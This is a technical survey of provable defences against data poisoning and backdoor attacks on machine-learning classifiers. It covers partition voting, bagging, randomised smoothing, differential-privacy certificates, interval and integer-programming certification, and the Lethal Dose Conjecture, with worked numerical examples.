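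*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with a hash function, which limits how many subsamples any one example can enter. It also uses integer programming, which searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to calculate how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change at once.

### Random label flips

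When the attacker can change only labels, the defender can keep all the examples and randomise the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider two classes and flip each label independently with probability q. If the attacker has already flipped r labels, the random flips partly hide the difference between the clean and poisoned labels.

They measure the remaining difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), so it grows with the number of malicious flips and shrinks to zero as q approaches one half. If a share p of the models votes for the winner, the decision is certified as long as

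r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

For p = 99 per cent, the formula certifies no flips at q = 0.1, 19 at q = 0.4 and 80 at q = 0.45. But the models learn less from noisier labels, so p usually falls as q rises.

Training thousands of models on differently flipped labels would take a lot of computation. Rosenfeld (2020) explains how a linear classifier avoids this in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. As in the label-only version of partition voting, the defender first uses a network to turn each image into features that flipped labels cannot affect. The classifier then fits the labels by least squares. For a given test input, this is equivalent to giving each training example a fixed weight α_i, adding up the weights of the examples labelled 1 and predicting class 1 if the total is at least one half. New labels y′ change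 only which weights are added, so the defender does not need to retrain the classifier.

The total is also a sum of independent random terms, which makes sampling unnecessary. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that such a sum falls below one half:

P(Σ α_i y′_i ≤ 1/2) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) ∏ E[e^(−tα_i y′_i)]

Here E is the average over the random flips. The method requires optimising only one number, t, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty. The method can also prove vote shares much closer to 100 per cent than 1,000 sampled votes could. At q = 0.4, a share of 99.9999 per cent certifies 76 flips instead of 19.

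Rosenfeld and colleagues report 75 per cent certified accuracy in telling handwritten ones from sevens when an attacker flips 4 per cent of the labels, which is enough to make an undefended neural network worse than guessing. Without an attack, the certified classifier was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent for the undefended one. On photographs of dogs and fish, certified accuracy was 81.3 per cent against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1 per cent.

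### Noise on the features

A bagging certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can control any model trained on it. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can change each image only slightly. Adding random noise to the features can then hide the change, just as randomly flipping labels can hide changes to the labels.

RAB, a defence against backdoors that Weber and colleagues published in 2023, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Its budget limits the straight-line distance between the clean and poisoned training sets, with each set treated as one long list of pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of distance 1, and so is changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each. For two classes, the certified distance is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the winning class's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse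 of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 1 and p = 99 per cent, the certified distance is about 2.33, which covers changes of distance 1 to each of five images (√5 ≈ 2.24) but not to each of six (√6 ≈ 2.45).

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAB's definition of robustness does not cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the test input, which backdoor attacks involve.

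BagFlip, which Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published in 2022, combines subsampling with random flips of features and labels. Its guarantee covers attacks that poison a limited number of training examples and change a limited number of features, by any amount, in each of them and in the test input. It can also cover changed labels, but only if features and labels have the same number of possible values and the same flip rate. It therefore cannot certify against changed labels when the data are black-and-white images of the ten digits, because each pixel has two possible values and each label has ten.

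| Method | What the defender randomises | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Labels | Number of flipped labels |
| Bagging | Choice of examples | Number of altered, inserted or removed examples, however large the changes |
| RAB | Features | Total distance over the whole training set |
| BagFlip | Choice of examples, features and labels | Number of altered examples, and number of changes in each and in the test input |

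### One framework for many budgets

Each of these methods needed its own proof. Combining subsampling with noise makes the ranking of altered training sets very complicated, because the same noisy set could have come from many different subsamples. Rose and Oprea propose a framework that builds the proof from separate parts.

The attacker may alter training examples but not insert or remove them. The attacker's budget limits the number of altered examples and the size of the changes to features, labels and the test input. The defender draws a random subsample, adds noise to its features and labels, adds noise to the test input, and counts the resulting model's prediction as a vote. The defender can leave out any of these kinds of randomness.

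The framework replaces the ranking with f-divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions Q and P are. Each has the form D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If Q and P are identical, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Examples include the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one event.

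To certify a decision, the defender first calculates an upper limit τ on the divergence that any attack within the budget can cause. The defender then groups the votes into three shares, for the winner, the runner-up and all other classes together. Grouping outcomes cannot increase a divergence, so the shares after poisoning must also lie within τ of the original shares. The defender searches all shares within this limit for the smallest lead of the winner over the runner-up, and certifies the decision if that lead is above zero. The search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably.

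Using several divergences at once narrows the range of possible shares. The best choice is the family of hockey-stick divergences. For a number β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest amount by which Q's probability for any event exceeds β times P's probability. If the defender knows these divergences exactly for all β, the guarantee is as strong as the one from the Neyman–Pearson argument.

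The remaining problem is to calculate τ when there are n^s possible subsamples. Rose and Oprea pair each clean subsample with its poisoned version and show that the total divergence is at most the average over these pairs. With Gaussian noise, the limit for each pair depends only on how many poisoned examples it contains, so subsamples of 100 fall into just 101 groups:

τ = Σ P(j poisoned examples in the subsample) × δ(ε√j / σ)

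Here ε is the largest change to each image, and δ(x) is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centres are x standard deviations apart. For total variation, δ(x) = 2Φ(x/2) − 1.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 60,000 training examples are poisoned and each subsample contains 100 examples. Now the attacker can change each image by at most distance 1, and the noise is 0.5. As before, 84.6 per cent of subsamples contain no poison and add nothing to the sum. Another 14.1 per cent contain one poisoned image, with δ equal to 0.68 instead of 1, and about 1.2 per cent contain two, with δ equal to 0.84. The sum is 0.107, so the vote margin must be more than 21.4 points, compared with 30.7 for plain bagging. If the attacker can change each image by distance 2, the required margin rises to 29.4 points and the noise brings almost no benefit.

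The framework gives the same certificates as BagFlip and, for altered examples, the same as those of Jia and colleagues. It also reproduces RAB's certificate when the budget is a total distance. For label flips it gives a stronger bound than the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but it needs a sample of trained models to estimate the vote shares. When the defender adds noise, the averaging step can weaken the certificate because it treats each noisy subsample as if it came with a list of the examples in it. Real models do not get this list, so they may be more robust than the certificate shows.

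Rose and Oprea tested the framework on MNIST with 10,000 models, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000, and on a two-class version of each. As in the calculation above, limiting the change to each image helped considerably at distance 1 on MNIST, but at distance 2 the certificates were almost the same as for plain bagging. Plain bagging was also more accurate without an attack. Gaussian noise worked best in most settings. Uniform and Laplace noise were competitive only when the budget limited the sum of the changes to all pixels.

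The largest gains were against backdoors. In distinguishing ones from sevens, RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5 per cent of the training set, while the new method kept more than 45 per cent certified accuracy at 2 per cent, or 260 images. If each of those images changes by distance 1, the total Euclidean distance for RAB is about 16. A subsample of 100 contains only about two of them, with a total distance of about 1.4, so the noise has a much smaller change to mask.

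Random labels were less useful, improving on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks, where certificates for ones and sevens reached 3.5 per cent of the training set. With ten classes, the damage to learning outweighed the protection. Rose and Oprea do not yet know how best to divide the randomness between subsampling and noise, and their certificates use no information about the learning algorithm.

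### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. It requires that a randomised procedure behave almost the same whether or not any one record is present. Formally, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any event B,

P(M(X) is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) is in B) + δ

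(ε, δ)-differential privacy limits how much any one training record, including a poisoned one, can affect what a learner outputs. It therefore limits how far poisoning can move each vote share. If the winner has share p₁ and the runner-up has share p₂, then after poisoning the winner has at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ) and the runner-up has at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ). The decision is certified if the first bound is larger than the second.

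When δ is zero, replacing ε with rε gives the guarantee for r changed records. With ε = 0.1 for one record and vote shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the certificate covers up to five changed records, because 1.8 × e^(−0.5) is above 1 and 1.8 × e^(−0.6) is below it.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu used differential privacy in 2019 to guarantee overall accuracy under poisoning, but not individual predictions. Jia and colleagues report that this guarantee certified nothing against 100 poisoned examples in the task with ones and sevens. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023. Saxena and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues' analysis of larger attacks did not account for more poisoned examples being able to push each training step further. They derived a corrected version for comparison.

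The learner in both cases is usually a neural network trained by DP-SGD, a private form of the standard training method. At each step, DP-SGD picks a small random batch of examples and calculates how each would change the model. It shortens any change above a fixed length, adds the changes together and adds Gaussian noise. A poisoned example is absent from most batches, and when it is present, the length limit restricts its influence and the noise partly hides it. To certify a prediction, the defender trains many models this way and combines their predictions by vote.

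A single pair (ε, δ) describes such a procedure only roughly. Saxena and colleagues use its whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. These δ values are the hockey-stick divergences again, with β = e^ε, so privacy researchers had already worked out many of the necessary calculations. Existing software can combine the profiles of all the training steps and then add noise on the test input, which extends the certificate to backdoors. To tighten the bound, they treat each mix of insertions and removals separately. Ten changes can be split between insertions and removals in eleven ways, and the certificate uses the weakest of the eleven results.

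They applied this to an image network pretrained on another large dataset, and report higher certified accuracy than the earlier privacy-based analysis. On CIFAR-10, each step used an average of 128 of the 50,000 images and added noise three times as large as the maximum length of one example's change. They found that a step with this much noise behaves much like a simple Gaussian shift. On that approximation, if 99 per cent of models agree on one of two classes, the prediction could be certified against about 48 insertions or removals after eight passes through the data. After sixteen passes, this would fall to about 34, because the poison has more chances to affect the model.

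Partition voting fits into the same framework if we treat it as choosing one of N parts at random and using the model trained on it. If R parts contain poison, the chance of choosing one of them is R/N. If the chosen part is clean, only the change to the test input matters. The combined profile is therefore R/N + (1 − R/N)δ_b(ε), where δ_b is the profile of the noise on the test input. This gives partition voting a certificate against backdoors, and the defender needs to train only N models.

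## What can be proved by analysing the learning algorithm itself?

The certificates from partition voting and bagging do not depend on how a model learns, and they assume that a poisoned example fully controls every model trained on it. A proof that uses the details of training can give stronger guarantees and cover a single model trained on all the data. However, each proof applies only to a particular kind of learner, and the calculations quickly become very large.

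### Filtering outliers before training

Steinhardt and colleagues study a defender who discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the remaining examples. The attacker can add up to εn poisoned examples to the n clean ones but cannot alter or remove the clean ones. This assumption fits systems that keep collecting reviews or user feedback, where anyone can add a record but changing an existing one would require breaking in. The defender needs some filter because a single poisoned example can sometimes move an unprotected model arbitrarily far.

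The filter uses the centroid of each class, the average of its examples. A "sphere" rule discards any example too far from the centroid of its labelled class. A "slab" rule does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. The defender might set the limits to discard 30 per cent of the data.

Training then minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), where x is the list of features, y is the label (+1 or −1), θ is the classifier's list of weights, and ⟨θ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. The loss is zero when y⟨θ, x⟩ is at least 1, which means the example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so an upper limit on the average loss also limits the share of errors.

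To bound the damage, Steinhardt and colleagues replace the loss on new data with the loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only increase the total, since losses are never negative. They also assume that the filter leaves all the clean examples in place. The defender's model minimises exactly this total, so the worst case is

M = max over D_p in F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

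where D_c is the clean data, D_p the poisoned data, F the set of examples that pass the filter, and L the total loss.

Computing M directly would mean searching through every possible poisoned dataset. It is easier to swap the order of the two players, so that the defender commits to θ first and the attacker responds. Knowing θ can only help the attacker, so the swap gives an upper bound. Against a fixed θ, the attacker also has a simple best reply, which is to find the single permitted example with the highest loss and add it εn times:

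U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Every θ gives a valid upper bound on M, and the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

The search runs for εn rounds, each of which finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current θ, records U(θ), and adjusts θ to reduce it. The lowest recorded value is the bound. The examples found form a candidate attack, and training on them shows how much damage an attacker can actually do. Because the hinge loss is convex, meaning that its graph has a single valley, the gap between the attack and the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

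Having both numbers helps in judging a defence, because a poor defence can look safe against a weak attack, and a loose bound can make a good one look useless. In these experiments, the candidate attack consistently did more damage than two standard attacks, one that flipped labels and one that adjusted the poisoned examples by gradient descent.

The first test was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, using 13,007 training images and a filter that knew the true centroids. When poisoned images equal to 30 per cent of that number, about 3,900, were added, the certified error was at most 7 per cent. The strongest attack tried produced an error of 4 per cent. For photographs of dogs and fish, the certified limit was 10 per cent, and no attack tried raised the error above 4 per cent.

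Film reviews from the website IMDB were much easier to attack. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to a training set of 25,000 (3 per cent) raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, although this filter also used the true centroids. The classifier used 89,527 features, each recording whether a review contained a particular word. Most of the words are weak evidence of whether a review is favourable, so the two centroids lie close together and the filter does little to constrain the attacker. The true worst case may be higher, since the upper bound for text is well above the error this attack caused. The gap is partly due to the bound allowing a word to be fractionally present, which is impossible in a real review.

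The certificates depend on two approximations that vote counting doesn't need. They treat the loss on clean training data as the loss on new data, which fails if the model overfits, and they ignore the clean examples that the filter removes, which fails if the filter is too strict.

### When poisoned data move the filter

No real defender knows the true centroids. If the defender estimates them from the received data, the attacker can shift the estimates. Steinhardt and colleagues found that, against such a filter, 30 per cent poison raised the error on ones and sevens from 1 to 40 per cent, far above the 7 per cent limit proved for the fixed filter. The error on dogs and fish rose from 1 to 22 per cent.

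If the two classes are equally large and the attacker gives all the poison the same label, that class contains 0.5n clean examples and 0.3n poisoned ones. Its estimated centroid therefore moves 37.5 per cent of the way from the true centroid to the average position of the poison. This shift also rotates the line between the centroids, and the slab with it. In the experiment, the attack placed almost all its poison at one point well outside the original limits, where it passed the rotated slab rule and the sphere rule alone could not stop it.

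By the same calculation, 5 per cent poison gives the attacker only 9 per cent of the average. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets at that level. But their guarantee that the bound and the attack converge no longer applies, because which poison is permitted now depends on the poison itself.

A proof about a fixed filter therefore doesn't cover a filter that learns from the same data. Such a filter is part of the learning algorithm, so the analysis has to include it. The shared image-scaling constants that Levine and Feizi found were a smaller case of the same problem. A defender can avoid the problem by setting the filter with trusted data that the attacker cannot alter. Partition voting also works if a separate filter is estimated within each part, because each filter can then affect only that part's vote.

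The 2017 method has two further limits. It needs the clean data, which a defender no longer has once the data is poisoned, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage. It also requires a convex loss. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one.

### Following every model that training could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* does not require convexity because it analyses each training step instead of the point where training ends. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the learner takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter (the network's adjustable numbers) changed slightly. It averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a small learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters.

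The certificate replaces each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have under any attack within the budget. The intervals start with zero width because the attacker does not control the initial values. The analysis also assumes that poisoning cannot change the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate. Each training step then requires four calculations:

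1. Pass each example through the network, using intervals instead of single numbers, to get a range for each output.
2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. Find the highest and lowest possible average gradient if up to n of the b examples in the batch are corrupt.
4. Subtract this range, multiplied by the learning rate, from the parameter intervals.

The third calculation depends on the kind of corruption. If the attacker can only remove examples, the average for one parameter is highest when the n examples with the smallest gradients disappear. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single replacement could have an unlimited gradient, so the learner must cut off every gradient entry at −κ and κ. The n replacements can then shift the sum by at most nκ in either direction, and the highest possible average is

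(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ) / b

Training ends with a box that contains every reachable model. To certify a prediction, the defender passes the test input through the network with these intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The defender can also let the test input vary at this stage, which extends the certificate to backdoors.

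The interval calculations typically add less than twice the time of ordinary training, whereas partition voting may require training hundreds of models. But the box tends to grow much larger than the set of models an attacker could produce.

Part of this growth comes from interval arithmetic rather than from poisoning. Suppose a parameter θ lies between 1 and 2, its gradient equals θ, and the learning rate is 0.5. A training step halves θ, so the true range afterwards is 0.5 to 1. But interval arithmetic treats the gradient and the parameter as independent. It subtracts a number between 0.5 and 1 from a number between 1 and 2, which gives a range of 0 to 1.5. This is three times as wide as the true range, and wider than the range before the step.

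Poison widens the intervals further. With replacements, the formula above adds at least 2αnκ/b to the width of every parameter interval at each step, where α is the learning rate. If α = 0.1, κ = 1 and one example in a batch of 100 is replaced, each step adds at least 0.002, so after 1,000 steps every interval is at least 2 wide. With batches of 1,000, each step adds at least 0.0002 and the learner processes the same amount of data in 100 steps, so the minimum width falls to 0.02. The intervals actually grow faster than this, because wide parameter intervals also produce wide gradient intervals. Useful guarantees therefore often require large batches or few passes through the data.

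The calculation also gives the attacker more freedom than the budget allows. It assumes the n most damaging examples can be chosen separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must corrupt the same n examples for all of them. It also allows n corruptions in every batch, although the attacker may have only n in the whole dataset. The bounds are even looser for classification with many classes, because the usual loss function is hard to bound tightly. Shapes other than boxes can preserve some of the relationships between parameters, but using them requires solving an optimisation problem at each step.

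### Solving the whole training run exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes all this slack by writing the poisoning, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. One set of binary variables records which training examples the attacker has changed. Another records which examples have a positive hinge loss at each training step, since only those affect the next update. Equations link the parameters from one step to the next, and the objective can be to maximise the number of errors on the test set.

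A solver computes both lower and upper bounds on the worst case. Any solution it finds is an actual attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. It also solves easier versions of the problem, in which a yes-or-no variable may take a value such as 0.4, and these give a limit that no attack can exceed. When the best attack found reaches this limit, the worst case is known exactly. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

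Unlike certified accuracy, the result measures the damage that one poisoned dataset can do to the whole test set.

A solver can handle only tiny problems. All the experiments used a one-hour limit per problem and a model with one linear layer.

| Data | Training examples | Task | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | Distinguish two species of flower | Replace 8 examples |
| Halfmoons | 100 | Separate two crescent-shaped groups of points | Flip labels |
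| Diabetes | 320 | Predict how far the disease has progressed | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove the worst case only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For six or more flips, the method still gave valid certificates but could not show that they were exact. On the diabetes data, the worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

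Interval methods certified zero accuracy in all these settings. The small datasets put these methods at a disadvantage. On Iris, for instance, training used batches of 20, so an attacker with eight replacements could control 40 per cent of a batch. The exact method's certificates are never weaker than the interval ones, because it uses the same interval calculations to set its starting limits.

Both methods certify one particular training run. A different random seed would change the initial parameters or the order of the examples, so the defender would have to repeat the analysis.

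### Why exact answers are hard even for linear classifiers

Finding the exact worst case can be hard even when there is no training run to reproduce. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can change labels and knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not how the victim trains it. It studies the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and also give one chosen test input the label the attacker wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data.

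The proof translates another problem, known to be hard in general, into this one. That problem is to find the smallest number of guards that can be placed at the junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. The translation turns each junction into a training example labelled −1 and each road into one labelled +1, and adds a test input that the attacker wants labelled −1. The features are arranged so that a classifier that gives the test input this label can fit a road's label only by giving a positive weight to at least one of the road's two junctions. A positive weight contradicts that junction's own label, so the attacker has to flip the junction's label. Flipping the road's label instead never reduces the total number of flips. The smallest number of flips therefore equals the smallest number of guards.

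The exact number is impractical to compute for large datasets, so RobustRange calculates a range for it. For the lower end, it divides the training data into parts, finds the exact number for each part with an integer-programming solver and adds the results. The sum cannot exceed the true number, because an attack on the whole dataset must also succeed on each part. For the upper end, it adds many copies of the test input with the attacker's label to the training data and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the test input that label, the number of original examples it gets wrong is an upper limit, because changing those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

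In one case, changing just two training labels led a linear classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4. The table shows averages over all test inputs for five of the 15 datasets.

| Data | Training examples | Features | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 16 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
| Essay scores | 11,678 | 768 | 0.00 | 350.85 |
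| Loan applications | 11,200 | 18 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 41 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |

The average lower limit was below one for 11 of the 15 datasets. Dividing the data makes the calculation possible but loses much of the information. If a part has fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels in it, so the part adds nothing to the sum. The limit also varied widely between inputs. On the census data, it was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5 per cent of them.

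The definition behind these limits requires a classifier that fits every label after the attack, so the lower limit is a certificate only for learners that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose 100 training examples have identical features, with 60 labelled "approve" and 40 labelled "refuse". No classifier can fit them all until at least 40 labels change, whatever the attacker wants. But a learner that predicts the majority label switches to "refuse" after 11 changes.

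The experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. On a dataset of film reviews, RobustRange's upper limit averaged 1,758 label changes. IP-Relabel, an older method which uses knowledge of the victim's training procedure, proposed an average of 67. Classifiers trained on those changed labels gave the answer the attacker wanted 61 per cent of the time.

### Very wide networks and flipped labels

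The problem is much easier when a learner's response to changed labels follows a simple formula, as it can for very wide neural networks. The neural tangent kernel assigns each pair of inputs a number that measures how strongly a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. As the layers become infinitely wide, training the network becomes equivalent to fitting a simpler model that depends on the training inputs only through these numbers.

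The simpler model is a support vector machine with the hinge loss and kernel regression with a squared-error loss. Kernel regression predicts from a weighted sum of the training labels.

LabelCert, which Sabanayagam and colleagues published in 2025, uses the link with support vector machines to certify predictions against flipped labels. The support vector machine gives each training example i a weight α_i between 0 and a chosen limit C. Its prediction for a test input t is the sign of

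Σ α_i y_i Q_ti

where y_i is the label, +1 or −1, and Q_ti is the kernel value for the pair. The weights depend on the labels, so each set of flips leads to different weights. LabelCert replaces the training problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, and gives a solver the task of finding the worst flips. The result is exact for the support vector machine, but the calculation is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

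*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* introduced ScaLabelCert in 2026. It chooses a very small C so that the weights don't depend on the labels. Every weight is guaranteed to equal C when, for each training example, the absolute kernel values between it and all the training examples sum to at most 1/C. The prediction is then the sign of Σ y_i Q_ti, and flipping a label only reverses the sign of its own term.

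To find the best attack, the method sorts the terms that support the current prediction and flips the labels with the largest terms until the total changes sign. No other choice of labels changes the prediction with fewer flips. Suppose the supporting terms are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and one term of −2 opposes the prediction, so the total is 10. Flipping the label of one of the 3s reduces the total by 6, to 4, and the prediction stands. Flipping the label of the other 3 brings the total to −2 and changes the prediction, so the certified radius is one flip.

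A similar method works for more than two classes and for kernel regression, where the weights depend on the kernel values and a regularisation parameter λ but again not on the labels. A linear fusion rule also sums weighted contributions, but a false report can take any value, whereas a flipped label can only reverse a contribution of fixed size.

This does not contradict the hardness result for linear classifiers, because that result lets the victim choose any classifier that fits the labels, whereas ScaLabelCert certifies one specific learner whose weights do not depend on the labels. In tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy with a small C remained competitive with that of larger values.

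### Combining the certificates of separate parts

The label-only version of partition voting assumes that a single flipped label is enough to change a base classifier's vote. EnsembleCert, from the same 2026 paper, instead calculates how many labels the attacker would have to flip in each base classifier's part of the data to make it vote for each class.

Suppose ten models cast seven votes for "cat" and three for "dog", and "cat" wins ties. The older certificate covers (7 − 3)/2 = 2 flips. To change the prediction, the attacker has to switch three of the "cat" models to "dog". If switching the seven "cat" models takes 5, 12, 15, 20, 30, 30 and 40 flips, the three that need the fewest take 32 in total, so the prediction is safe against 31 flips.

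With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Switching a model's vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two votes. Switching it from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, closes the gap by only one but may take fewer flips. Choosing the changes that close the gap with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and the numbers of votes are small enough for a standard algorithm to solve it quickly. It is enough to find the fewest flips each rival needs to overtake the current winner, because the decision still changes if a third class ends up ahead of both.

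On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression and strong regularisation (λ = 100), ten parts gave a median certified radius of 219 flips. The older certificate reached 173 with 1,000 parts, so the newer one certified about 26.5 per cent more flips with a hundredth as many models. These medians cover only correctly classified images. On handwritten digits, with λ = 0.1, 12 parts certified a median of 356 flips, while 1,200 parts certified only 82.

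A model trained on 5,000 examples is much harder to change than one trained on 50. When the training data is split into very small parts, one flipped label can change a vote, so EnsembleCert gives the same answer as counting votes.

However, the gain depends on the type of base classifier. With weak regularisation, a few flips can change even a model trained on a large part, and on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.01 the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. Levine and Feizi's base classifiers reached a median of 392 flips on the same photographs, well above 219. Heavy partitioning is therefore unnecessary for some robust learners, but the result does not set a new record for certified robustness.

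The same paper also gives results that cast doubt on dividing the data at all. A single very wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had some predictions certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2 per cent of the labels. Vote counting with 1,000 parts can never certify a prediction against more than 500. In distinguishing ones from sevens, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 per cent when that of the best ensemble, which had ten parts, had fallen to zero.

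All these certificates cover only flipped labels. The CIFAR-10 tests used features learned from clean images, as Levine and Feizi's label-only version does, and the model trained on those features was very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step.

The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output can differ from that of the support vector machine by an amount proportional to ln w/√w, with high probability. This expression is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of one million, so the difference shrinks slowly. A prediction with a narrow lead could change in a real network even though the certificate holds for the infinite one.

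For networks of ordinary width, EnsembleCert can use Abstract Gradient Training to estimate how many label flips are needed to change each base classifier's vote. The defender tests the classifier against one flip, then two, and so on until the interval method can no longer certify it. The first number that fails is a lower bound on the flips needed to change the vote to any other class. On CIFAR-10, this certified many more predictions than counting votes alone, but repeating the interval calculation for each number of flips takes so long that the experiment covered only a few parts and base classifiers with a single linear layer.

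## How much poisoning can any defence tolerate, and at what cost?

A tighter proof can show that a defence withstands more poisoning than its old certificate covered. But with enough poisoning, the data no longer contain the information needed to identify the right answer, and no defence can help. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes an estimate of how much poisoning that takes.

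### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Suppose the most data-efficient learning algorithm needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples, counting both insertions and removals. They don't specify the constant, and they assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

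If the training set has N = 50,000 examples and the learner needs n = 500 of them, the ceiling is about 100 poisoned examples. At that point one example in 500 is poisoned, so a learner that draws 500 will draw one poisoned example on average. An algorithm that needs only 250 examples raises the ceiling to about 200. The ceiling also depends on the input. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so n is smaller and the attacker needs more poisoned examples.

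Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this ceiling. Suppose the defender splits N = 50,000 examples into 100 parts of n = 500, and 80 models vote for the right answer while the other 20 all vote for the same wrong one. The certified radius is (80 − 20)/2 = 30, or 0.3 × N/n. If the algorithm needs only 250 examples, there are 200 parts, and a vote of 160 to 40 gives a radius of 60, again 0.3 × N/n. If the conjecture is true and the base classifiers use the most data-efficient algorithm, another defence could improve on partition voting only by a constant factor. In October 2026, Rose and Oprea still described voting as the most popular route to provable robustness.

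Ordinary training can tolerate far less poisoning than the best possible defence. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and two-layer neural networks.

### Where the ceiling is proved

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks. In one, the learner can sort the inputs perfectly into k clusters and only has to learn each cluster's label. It needs on the order of k examples, because with far fewer it will probably have none from the cluster of the input it must classify. To make it fail on a picture of a cat, the attacker can swap the label "cat" throughout the training set with the label the learner is least likely to give this picture. The learner treats all label names alike, so "cat" becomes its least likely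 answer. The swap changes about 2N/k examples.

In Levine and Feizi's experiment with ones and sevens, their vote withstood flips of 45.8 per cent of the labels. This is close to half, and if an attacker flipped half the labels in each cluster, the labels would carry no information.

In the other task, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise them. With 1,000 possible inputs and 50,000 examples, each input appears about 50 times. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing the input it must classify. The attacker needs to relabel only the 50 or so copies of that input.

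A more general argument compares two possible worlds where the same input has different right answers. Suppose their data distributions differ by 0.2 per cent in total variation. To give the right answer 90 per cent of the time in both worlds, a learner needs at least 0.8/0.002 = 400 examples. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by replacing 0.2 per cent of the examples, which is 100 out of 50,000. Both numbers depend on the distance between the distributions, as the conjecture requires.

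But 400 is only a minimum, and with noisy labels the learner may need far more. If identical inputs are labelled "busy" 51 per cent of the time and "free" otherwise, a learner needs about 4,100 labels to identify the more common one with 90 per cent reliability, so N/n is about 12. Yet a majority vote over all 50,000 labels, split 25,500 to 24,500, withstands nearly 500 flips. For noisy data, then, N/n is a ceiling only if the constant factor may grow with the noise. The same gap exists in a third setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, in which each class forms a round cloud of points, because they again prove only a minimum for n.

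Results about average error support the conjecture more firmly. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* covers the case where some classifier in a chosen family makes no errors and an attacker replaces a share η of the training data after seeing the test input. The lowest error any learner can guarantee is then proportional to dη, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

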